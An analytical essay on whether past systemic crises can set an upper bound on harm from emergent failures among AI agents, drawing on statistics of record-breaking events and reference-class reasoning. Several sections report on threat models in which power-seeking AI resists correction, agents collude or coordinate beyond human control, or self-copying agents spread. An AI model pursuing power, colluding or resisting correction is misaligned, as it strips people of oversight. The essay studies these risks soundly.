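# Whether historical systemic crises can bound the harm from emergent AI agent failures

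## What the upper-bound argument says

Proponents of the upper-bound argument look at the worst crises that nobody planned, such as depressions, market crashes and blackouts, and infer that accidents caused by large numbers of AI systems should do no more harm than those crises did. An upper bound is a figure that the harm, or its probability, should not exceed. With a sound upper bound, a regulator could rank such accidents against other dangers without first predicting how any particular AI system will behave.

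An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software or machines with little step-by-step human direction, such as a program that trades shares for its owner. An agent population is a large group of AI agents that act in the same environment and affect one another, such as the trading programs of thousands of investors in one stock market.

An emergent failure is a harmful collective outcome that arises from participants' interaction and that none of them intended. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues produced a small example in simulation. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, although each had learned a sound rule. Models without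 this training failed in 2 of 40. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, makes the general point that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a whole.

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system, such as banking, power supply or food markets. The usual example is the 2008 financial crisis, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses as a parallel for AI. In its account, the crisis grew out of choices that looked reasonable to each institution, and no single bank's decision caused it. Many such crises involve a cascade, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. For example, when one power line trips, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may then trip too.

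*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional cascade among AI agents in July 2028. A minor bug at an internet provider prompts companies' agents to move their work to other cloud firms. Agents at those firms treat the surge in requests as a possible attack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Hundreds of people die and stock markets lose trillions of dollars before a shutdown of all markets and a huge effort by technicians restore some order. Although the story is a warning, its death toll and financial losses are well within the range of past crises, so it is consistent with the upper bound.

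### Accidents and takeovers

The bound covers only emergent failures, not deliberate takeover, in which AI systems seek power and hold on to it against human opposition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best-known reason for separating the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He writes that the damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive, whereas a capable power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it.

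Carlsmith's example of the milder case is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to serve towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system can do no more harm than the control it already has allows, and it does not resist correction. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and fix such a problem before it threatened humanity's future. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%. A bound on harm from accidents does not lower that estimate.

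Some failures are hard to classify as either accidents or takeovers. Carlsmith also discusses an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads even though it plans nothing. An error that copied itself from agent to agent would resemble the virus more than the plane crash. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group of agents could develop goals that nobody can attribute to any one member. Anyone who defends a bound has to decide in advance how to classify such cases, because otherwise they could relabel any accident that exceeds the bound as a takeover.

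### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Unplanned collective failures have happened often.
2. The worst of them were severe, but humanity survived them and recovered.
3. Emergent failures in agent populations are failures of the same kind.
4. So the harm from emergent failures in agent populations should stay within the range that past crises have already covered.

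The argument depends mostly on the words "of the same kind", and there is a fair case for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes systemic risks as agent-agnostic, meaning that they arise whoever or whatever the participants are. In finance, heavy borrowing, the rush for safe assets during a panic and mistrust among firms have been behind almost every crisis since 1763, and AI may well amplify those weaknesses without adding a new one. But amplification weakens the case for the bound, because a crisis with familiar causes can still be larger than any before it.

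It is also unclear how broad a "kind" should be. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, argue that systemic risks depend on the sector. A coordinated attack by computer viruses could black out a power network almost at once, while a gas network under a similar attack would still have gas in its pipes. If they are right, a record of bank failures may be of little use for judging agents that run a power grid, and anyone building a bound must decide which past events to base it on, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

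Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is only a reasonable expectation, because every record-breaking crisis was worse than any recorded before it.

### How far anyone has made the argument

The full argument rarely appears in print. Writers usually rely on one part of it, or treat a past crisis as the natural comparison without claiming that it sets an upper limit on harm. Carlsmith's remarks on passive damage support the idea that accidents stay limited, but he does not tie the limit to the worst crisis on record.

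The economist Robin Hanson came closer in a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways humans might lose control. In one, AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes, gradually displace human judgment. In the other, influence-seeking systems become so entrenched that society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems break down together.

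Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), answered that economists already have a large literature on agency failures, cases in which someone you pay to act for you delivers less than you wanted. Models in that literature typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still "limited and modest". Hanson concludes that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is different.

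Hanson's argument leaves a gap as support for an upper bound because it limits the share lost but not the total. He expects losses to grow roughly in line with activity, so people who do twice as much through agents lose about twice as much. An economy that ran mostly on AI agents could therefore lose far more than any past economy even if he is right. Agency models also mainly describe the relation between an employer and a hired agent, which differs from a cascade among millions of agents with different owners.

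### Barten's estimate

Otto Barten, who also replied to Christiano, gave the clearest statement of a closely related bound in a post on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance that Christiano's two scenarios lead to an existential event at less than 0.1%, where an existential event means human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

Barten mainly argues that uncoordinated breakdown is unlikely to kill everyone. Some peoples in the Amazon and on remote islands have barely any contact with the rest of the world and need nothing from it to survive. Billions more people do not depend heavily on technology such as AI, and low-tech fallbacks could keep farming and transport going. Collapse is not necessarily permanent either. Barten estimates that the world recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years. A permanent dystopia would need systems that work well,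 which is the opposite of widespread failure.

He makes four assumptions about the AIs involved:

- Each AI is far from being able to take over by itself. If many of them could, Barten reasons, the first conflict over resources would set off a takeover before any slow breakdown had time to happen.
- Each AI runs only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%.
- The AIs have different goals and mostly do not coordinate. An American advertising company's system has little reason to increase the influence of a Chinese military system, so Barten expects separate failures in different directions.
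- The AIs enter service at different times, probably years apart. Lawsuits, public anger and new regulation can then correct early mistakes.

One commenter thought the four assumptions had almost no bearing on the scenario that worries people. Barten had supposed that if an AI-run company used too much oxygen, there would be an outcry and plenty of time to regulate. The commenter replied that this holds only while humans still control the media and government, and that later the AIs would settle such matters among themselves. Another expected AIs to coordinate readily, since they would gain from trade and their training would reward cooperation. A third pointed out that humans have wiped out many species without planning to, and put the chance of human extinction in Christiano's scenario at about 90%. Another objection was that humanity might survive but remain permanently stuck in a bad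 society.

Barten revised his view after reading these comments. He now thought Christiano was describing systems that already exceed human abilities and hold posts such as chief executive or head of state. He agreed that such systems could cause extinction if they all worked together. He still thought this unlikely, partly because he expected a journalist AI to expose a chief-executive AI's misconduct and a policymaker AI to then write rules against it. But he had become less confident about giving an upper bound on the risk.

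Neither the 0.1% figure nor the 90% figure was calculated, and they differ mostly because they are based on different ideas of what "failure" means. Remote peoples and low-tech farms are good evidence against extinction if machines simply stop working, but much weaker evidence if the machines keep working and gradually take over land and resources that people need.

The assumptions that AIs differ in their goals and arrive years apart also look doubtful for agents that share an underlying model. Two such agents can make the same mistake on the same day even if their owners are rivals. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj (2026) notes that financial stability depends on firms mostly getting into trouble for separate reasons, and argues that agents built on one model undermine that.

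Even if Barten's argument is right, it does little to bound harm short of extinction. A collapse on the scale of Rome's would not count as an existential event under his definition, but it would be far worse than a depression or a blackout.

### The case that interacting agents are different

Hammond and colleagues start from nearly the opposite assumption. They hold that interacting advanced agents pose different risks from single agents or less advanced technologies, and that efforts to make single agents safe will not necessarily address those risks. Even agents that faithfully serve their owners can come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

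They sort the failures into three modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the driving experiment. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as by fixing prices in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (new goals or abilities at the level of the group) and security weaknesses.

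Part of their case is that AI changes the networks through which failures spread. The networks may be much larger because software is easy to copy. Agents also act faster than people, and general-purpose agents can connect to more things. Small errors then have more chances to build up. In one of the team's experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

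This seriously challenges the premise that agent failures are of the same kind as past crises. It challenges the bound itself less, because a risk can be new without being larger. Hammond and colleagues describe their examples as "at a more modest scale" than those of writers on existential risk, and they don't estimate how bad the worst case could be. Three of their own 13 case studies are historical, including the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. They also expect better communication to reduce miscoordination, though greater ability could make conflict worse.

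Other writers think unintended failures could exceed every precedent. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine agent causing it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

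Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is perhaps the most relevant to the bound, because he assumes that AI agents will not be insatiable and that change will come slowly enough for humans to engage with it, yet still finds routes to existential catastrophe. In one of them, competition pushes powerful groups to hand most decisions to AI systems, whose interactions then shape society with nobody in charge. Nobody has lived in a society run that way, and Bales concludes that people should be more open to unprecedented levels of harm. He claims only that such scenarios are plausible enough to explore, but a defender of the bound cannot ignore them, since a single workable route to harm beyond the historical record would break the bound.

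### What a bound needs

For past crises to set a credible ceiling on emergent failures, five conditions have to hold.

1. The measure of harm is the right one. A famine can kill a great many people while barely showing up in figures for lost production, so a bound in money may say almost nothing about deaths.
2. The past cases are comparable with the agent population in question, including its sector, its size and the ways its members affect one another.
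3. The record is complete. If the worst disasters left the fewest records, the historical maximum is too low, and so is any bound that rests on it.
4. The limits that contained past losses still work. This is already in doubt in finance, where, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the tools for managing system-wide risk focus on human failure and not on failures that emerge between agents.
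5. AI agents open no new route to larger losses. This is probably the hardest condition to establish, because past crises can show which routes existed before but not which ones agents might add.

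## Stating a bound that can be tested

The claim that agent failures should do no more harm than the worst past crisis could mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. Otto Barten's figure of 0.1% limits a probability. Robin Hanson's point about agency failures concerns the average loss people should expect. The four-premise argument treats the largest past event as a maximum. Readers may also take "upper bound" to mean that a larger loss is physically impossible, which none of these arguments shows.

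| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | No failure can kill more people than are alive | A law of nature, or a fixed stock that the loss must come out of |
| Limit on yearly probability | The chance of a failure that kills a million people is below 1 in 1,000 a year | Many years of comparable experience, or a well-supported model of how often large losses occur |
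| Limit on expected loss | Failures cost less than $50 billion a year on average | The same, plus evidence about how much rare, giant losses add to the average |
| Past maximum | No failure will cost more than the 2008 crisis did | A reason why the worst event so far is also the worst possible |

Anyone stating a bound also has to name the agent population, the measure of harm and the period, whichever claim they choose. A testable version might read: "In any year up to 2035, the probability that AI agents trading American shares unintentionally cause more than $1 trillion in lost output is below 1 in 1,000." Lost output here means production that would have happened without the crisis. The statement could be wrong, but people can agree on what would count against it.

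### Physical ceilings

Upper bounds on harm that are certain tend to be too high to be useful. For example, an accident cannot kill more people than are alive, but knowing this does not help a regulator who has to rank agent failures against pandemics. A tighter upper bound would be more useful but is much harder to prove.

American dam builders have long faced this problem. They design for "probable maximum precipitation", which the US weather agency NOAA has defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, season, duration and storm area. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), nobody has yet made a compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials points out that some storms have exceeded the official maximum. The proposed new definition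 replaces the physical maximum with a depth of rain that has an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year.

Engineers have used the old standard for more than 75 years, and the National Academies describe it as successful for dams and nuclear plants. So a figure can be good enough to design with even if it isn't a true maximum. But dam builders could draw on long rainfall records, and there is no comparable record for large populations of AI agents.

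The closest thing to an upper bound on the harm from agents is probably a hard limit on what they control, such as the money in the accounts they trade. That would cap the direct losses in those accounts, but not the losses to lenders and employers as a failure spreads, who may bear most of the harm in a systemic crisis.

### Why the worst past crisis is not a ceiling

Suppose the sizes of n past crises and the next one all come from the same continuous distribution, and their order is random. Each of the n + 1 crises is then equally likely to be the largest, so the next one sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1). Krug sets out this argument in *Records in a changing world* and shows that the result doesn't depend on the distribution's shape.

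With 20 past crises, the chance that the next one is the worst yet is 1 in 21, or about 5%. But a bound usually has to hold for more than one further crisis. By the same reasoning, if there have been n crises so far, the chance that at least one of the next m exceeds the old record is m/(n + m). A bound set at the worst of 20 past crises therefore has a 50% chance of being exceeded within the next 20.

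The worst failure so far is an even less reliable bound when the number of failures is growing. Krug reviews a model that the statistician Yang devised to explain why athletes break Olympic records so often. If the number of competitors grows by a factor g between Games, the chance of a new record at each Games settles at (g − 1)/g instead of falling towards zero. Yang estimated growth of 8% per Games, which gives a chance of about 7%, too low to explain how often records fell. Agent populations could grow far faster. If the number of agent failures doubled every year, about half of all years would bring a new worst case, even if each failure were no more dangerous than before.

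How far the new record exceeds the old one depends on how quickly very large events become rare. Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The number a is the tail index, and a lower index means more very large events. If the old record is M, the probability that a loss exceeds kM, given that it exceeds M, is (kM)⁻ᵃ / M⁻ᵃ = k⁻ᵃ, which does not depend on M.

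| Tail index | Chance that a new record is at least 10 times the old one | Median size of a new record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times the old one |
| 1 | 10% | 2 times |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4 times |

These chances assume that a crisis has already broken the record. The chance that the next crisis will be at least ten times worse than any before it is the corresponding chance multiplied by 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past crises. For 20 past crises and a tail index of 1, this is about 0.5%. How much a 0.5% chance matters depends on how bad the worst past crisis was.

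Low tail indices are common in practice. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Estimates for operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures, range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business, with six below 1. Cyber losses look like the closest match to failures of software agents, and at an index of 0.65 about 22% of new records would be at least ten times the old one. Returns on financial assets have thinner tails, so the answer depends a good deal on which losses one uses for comparison.

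An estimate of the tail index depends on very few events, because analysts calculate it from the largest losses alone. One rule of thumb that Chen and Wang cite is to use the top 1% to 5% of the sample, which would leave between two and ten events from a list of 200 crises. A tail index for systemic crises reported to two decimal places is therefore probably more precise than the data can support.

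### Limits on expected loss

A limit on expected loss can be harder to defend than a ceiling, even though it sounds more modest. Losses of $10–100 billion are about ten times larger than losses of $1–10 billion. With a tail index of 2, they are also a hundred times rarer, so they add only a tenth as much to the average. The contributions shrink quickly enough as losses grow that the total is finite.

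If a power law has a tail index of 1, losses in each band are ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the band below, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. With an index of 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below it. If losses have no ceiling, the bands go on forever, so the mean is infinite whenever the tail index is 1 or less.

No real crisis costs an infinite amount. In practice, an infinite mean shows up as an average that never settles, because it drifts down during quiet years and jumps when the next giant loss arrives. Chen and Wang defend using infinite-mean models for finite losses, arguing that these models often fit the data better. Analysts can make the mean finite by cutting off the tail at a chosen size, but Chen and Wang warn that the result may then depend on the cutoff or even mislead.

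Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, imposed a ceiling more carefully. They studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated a tail index of about 0.65, which would imply an infinite mean death toll. But a war cannot kill more people than exist, so they set the ceiling H at the world population, then 7.2 billion.

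The standard methods for heavy tails assume that there is no ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb therefore converted the number of deaths, Y, into a new variable that can grow without limit:

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest death toll in the analysis. The conversion leaves the tolls of most wars almost unchanged, so 72 million becomes about 72.4 million. It increases tolls near the ceiling much more, and a toll of 99% of humanity becomes about 33 billion. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the converted figures and converted the result back, so that no predicted death toll could exceed the world's population.

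The resulting mean was finite but much higher than the average of the recorded wars. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the 2015 population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the corrected mean was 36.9 million. With other thresholds, the corrected mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average. The tail index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials in which up to 10% of the larger conflicts were randomly dropped.

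The recorded mean was too low because a sample of a heavy-tailed variable usually contains too few of the very large events that contribute most of the mean. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a less technical version, Cirillo and Taleb put the probability of a war that kills about 800 million people at 0.1%. That would be roughly 11 times the toll of the Second World War, the deadliest conflict in their data before scaling for population.

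Wars are deliberate, so these figures are not evidence about accidents among AI agents. The method still applies, but the mean it produces depends on the assumed ceiling. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion, the corrected mean rose from 36.9 to 40.4 million, even though no war on record has killed more than 19% of the world's population. World population is at least a known number, but anyone who wants to bound the expected financial loss from agent failures would have to defend a ceiling in dollars, unless they could show that the tail index is safely above 1.

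### Limits on yearly probability

For most purposes, a limit on yearly probability seems the best of the four, since it allows for a larger loss and quantifies how unlikely that loss is. The simplest way to get one is the rule of three, which drug regulators use when a side effect has not appeared in a clinical trial. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

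The rule comes from working out which probabilities would make the clean record surprising. If the event has probability p per trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is above about 30. Eighty years without a certain kind of collapse therefore support an upper limit of about 3.75% a year. A limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would require about 3,000 years without such a collapse.

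The result is an upper limit, so the true probability may be far lower. It also depends on an accurate count of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For AI agents, the bigger problem is probably that the trials aren't independent. If a million agents trade for a year and share a model and a market, a single flaw could make them all fail at once. They don't amount to a million trials, and for a market-wide failure that year may be closer to one trial.

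When smaller events have happened often, analysts can use them to estimate the probability of a large one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. After they removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count, the largest remaining event had about 500 deaths.

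They then drew 10,000 resamples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the attacks in each with at least ten deaths, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the whole period would kill 2,749 or more people. The average chance was 30% with a power law, or 35% when they let the starting point of the tail vary. Two other heavy-tailed curves gave 19% and 11%. An attack of this size was therefore not extremely unlikely, even though it was more than five times as deadly as any other in the data. Anyone who had used the past maximum as a ceiling in 2000 would have been badly wrong within two years.

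The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, and the 90% interval around the highest ran from 18% to 67%. Even over 13,000 events were not enough to determine which curve was right. With only a few dozen financial crises, there will be more room for disagreement.

The forecast depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack of that size during 2012–2021 if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4–12% if there were 400, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. A bound on agent failures would need a similar forecast of how many failures to expect, and a bound that holds for today's agent population may not hold if that population grows fivefold.

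This approach also makes it possible to check a bound before any disaster happens. If the chance of a $1 trillion loss is limited to 1 in 1,000 a year and the tail index is 1, losses above $10 billion should happen less than once in ten years. If they happen every year, either the bound is wrong or the tail is thinner than assumed. With an index of 2, the same limit would allow ten such losses a year, so anyone proposing a bound has to state the index in advance. Otherwise they could choose an index afterwards to fit almost any run of small failures.

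The check works only if the same process produces small and large events. Clauset and Woodard think this is plausible for terrorism. They also assume that the process stays the same over time, but doubt that this holds in the long run because technology and politics change. Their figures also reflect past efforts at prevention. If the safeguards that stopped some past crises from growing do not work on AI agents, the historical frequency of large losses will be too low an estimate for agent failures.

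### A bound from survival, and why new technology breaks it

The clean record for human extinction is far longer than for any financial or political disaster. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Natural causes include asteroids, volcanic eruptions and anything else our ancestors faced, known or unknown.

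If the risk of extinction is a constant r per year, the chance of surviving t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is 10%, which gives a tighter but less certain limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, tightens that limit to 1 in 870,000. They also tested whether the fact that only survivors can do the calculation biased their results, and found little bias in the models they considered plausible.

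This is about as good as a bound from history gets. It needs no list of dangers and no theory of how extinction would happen. It does assume that the risk today is no higher than the average risk over the period of survival. That is reasonable for asteroids, which are no more frequent now than they were 100,000 years ago.

A new technology breaks the assumption because humanity survived nearly all of the past two hundred thousand years without it. Only a few decades of that record include nuclear weapons, and fewer still include AI agents. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore exclude man-made risks from the bound, and they name artificial general intelligence among the technologies that might create new ones. For a danger that comes only from large agent populations, the count of years has to start when those populations appeared. Three years without such a disaster would give a 95% upper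 limit of about 63% on its annual probability, which is too high to be useful.

We can still learn something from old records about dangers that technology only amplifies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a natural disease that spreads further because of modern travel. Anyone who believes that such diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of human extinction must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest limit on that risk.

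The upper-bound argument could use the same reasoning. Suppose 300 comparable years have passed without a banking collapse of a given size, so the upper limit on the chance of one is about 1% a year. A critic who thinks AI agents raise that chance to 10% then has to explain at least a tenfold increase, and a defender of the bound has to show that faster trading, shared models and closer links between firms would not together cause an increase that large. This only helps with kinds of collapse that could have happened in those 300 years, because there is no past rate to multiply if agents can cause a collapse in a way that was impossible before.

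## Choosing which past crises to compare

A bound based on 20 past crises or 300 comparable years depends on what counts as comparable. A reference class is the set of past events used to make an estimate about a new one. A car insurer, for example, may set a driver's premium from the accident record of drivers in her city. But she also belongs to the classes of drivers her age and owners of the same car model, and each class may have a different accident rate.

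Choosing which past crises to compare with AI agent failures raises the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that no informative theory of probability escapes the problem. His remedy was to treat all probabilities as conditional. On this view, people can state the probability of a crisis among AI agents only under a condition, such as given that it resembles a bank run or given that it resembles an epidemic. Hájek accepted that people would still have to decide which of those probabilities to act on.

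The choice of past events affects some forecasts more than others. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, a variation insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with past cases. In 2015 a Greek exit from the eurozone seemed unique, but a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, states' withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

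*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools therefore help an insurer with a million customers more than they help a regulator who needs one bound on the harm from agent populations.

### Why forecasters start from past frequencies

People who plan a task in detail tend to underestimate how long it will take. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. They would probably have predicted better by asking when they had finished in earlier years.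 Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means setting aside the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out.

Some of the best evidence for the method comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament on political and economic questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25–30%. Trained forecasters noted which parts of their training they used for each prediction, and those who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, puts the gain from training at around 10%, though the training also covered statistical models and common biases.

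This is a good reason to begin with past frequencies, but it is weaker evidence that they work for large agent populations, which have far fewer precedents than most questions about politics and the economy.

### How people pick the class that suits them

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about how to choose comparison cases in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), an email exchange on when advanced AI might arrive. Yudkowsky held that past statistics help only when the new case is almost the same as the old ones, and that no such cases exist for AI. Hanson replied that someone could take all predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented and count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had a good idea of what that count would show, and asked why he hadn't chosen predictions by people whose names end in N.

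By 2010, writers had placed self-improving AI in at least three rival reference classes. One writer on LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of much faster growth. From those cases he extrapolated an economy that doubles every one to two weeks. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he had called such transitions far more potent than fire, writing or computers. Yudkowsky would have grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

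Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He suspected that people search for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold, then present that conclusion as if they had derived it from the class. Hanson replied that he had engaged with many other arguments, and that people should compare how reliable different abstractions have been. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't help much when no class has a track record for the question at hand.

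*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) criticizes the use of the term "outside view" to lend the credibility of reference classes to weaker methods, such as dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He would call a comparison an analogy if it has only a few cases or a loose similarity. By this standard, a comparison between AI agents and the 2008 financial crisis is an analogy. It may suggest how agents could fail, but a single event isn't enough to estimate how often such failures would happen.

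One reviewer thought Kokotajlo went too far in asking people to drop the term, and would have asked them only to explain what they meant by it. The explanation is what matters for a bound, so anyone who proposes one should name the class and list its members.

### Eight candidate classes

Four features of emergent failures help narrow the choice of past crises. Nobody plans the outcome, many agents adapt to one another, the failure spreads as they interact, and the agents doing the harm may be able to reproduce because software is easy to copy.

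| Class | Nobody planned the outcome | Many adaptive units | Spreads by interaction | Units can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crises and depressions | Yes | Yes: banks, firms and savers | Yes | No |
| Market crashes | Yes | Yes: traders and their programs | Yes | No |
| Blackouts | Usually | Few: most equipment follows fixed rules | Yes | No |
| Famines | Often, but some followed from deliberate policy | Yes: households, traders and governments | Partly, through prices and hoarding | No |
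| Epidemics | Usually | Yes: pathogens evolve and people change their behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Wars | No, though the scale may surprise those who start them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computer worms | Rarely: someone writes and releases them | Few: most copies behave alike | Yes | Yes |
| Invasive species | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Epidemics and invasive species do best on these tests. Banking crises and market crashes fail only the reproduction test, so they look like the closest match for trading programs that cannot start new copies of themselves. If agents can rent computers and launch more agents, leaving out epidemics is hard to justify.

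A class of crises can also be useful for one part of a bound and not for another. Computer worms do poorly on two of the four tests, but they show how fast a failure can spread through software. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within about ten minutes. Invasive species do well on all four tests, but they mostly harm other species, so they give no direct figure for human deaths or lost money.

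### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt built a reference class from the deadliest events in history, whatever their cause. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and calculated the share of the world's population that each event killed. He left out genocides because many coincided with wars whose death tolls already included them. He also considered technological disasters, but their tolls were all much smaller.

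His broader list has 85 events: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. A stricter list, limited to events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, has 17: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, which works out to about a 2% chance of one starting in any given year.

Above the 1% threshold, the frequency of events was roughly inversely proportional to their death rate, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. Events that kill 10% of humanity should therefore be a tenth as common as those that kill 1%. That is 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance of such an event over 25 years.

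The pattern cannot hold at every size. If extended to human extinction, it would imply a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated any yearly rate above 1 in 14,000 as almost ruled out, though only for extinction from natural causes. The pattern also overestimates smaller events. It implies a rate of 20% a year for events killing 0.1% of humanity, while Steinhardt found about 8%. Either the true curve has a different shape or the records omit many smaller disasters.

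The records are probably incomplete in other ways. Steinhardt suspects that reporting bias explains why catastrophes appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Two statistical tests found no significant change in the rate from decade to decade between 1500 and 1900. The rate fell after about 1950. Steinhardt thinks the decline in famines may last, but is less sure about the decline in wars. Counting only from 1950 would give a much lower base rate, so the choice of period can matter as much as the choice of events.

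Calendar time may not be the right unit for measuring how often catastrophes happen. World output doubled as many times after 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they should now be far more frequent than in the past. Steinhardt saw no sign of this but had not examined it in detail.

Wars don't belong in a class of unplanned failures, but 12 of the 17 deadliest events remain after the five wars are removed. If the mix has been similar since 1500, removing wars would lower the base rate from about 2% to 1.4% a year. The data also don't separate wars cleanly from other events, since the Taiping Rebellion appears twice, as a war and as a famine.

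None of the 17 is a financial crisis or a blackout, so measuring harm in deaths gives an almost entirely different starting list than measuring it in money.

Steinhardt's other class was the extinction of animal species. The normal rate is about one extinction per species per million years, so around 4% of species should disappear in 40,000 years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammals went extinct. He follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, which concluded that humans were the main cause and climate change contributed. Losses were lightest in Africa, where other mammals had evolved alongside humans. In the past 500 years, a few percent of all species have gone extinct, about ten times the normal rate, mainly because of habitat destruction and invasive species.

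Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans were unusual in that they could switch to other food, coordinate their hunting and use tools.

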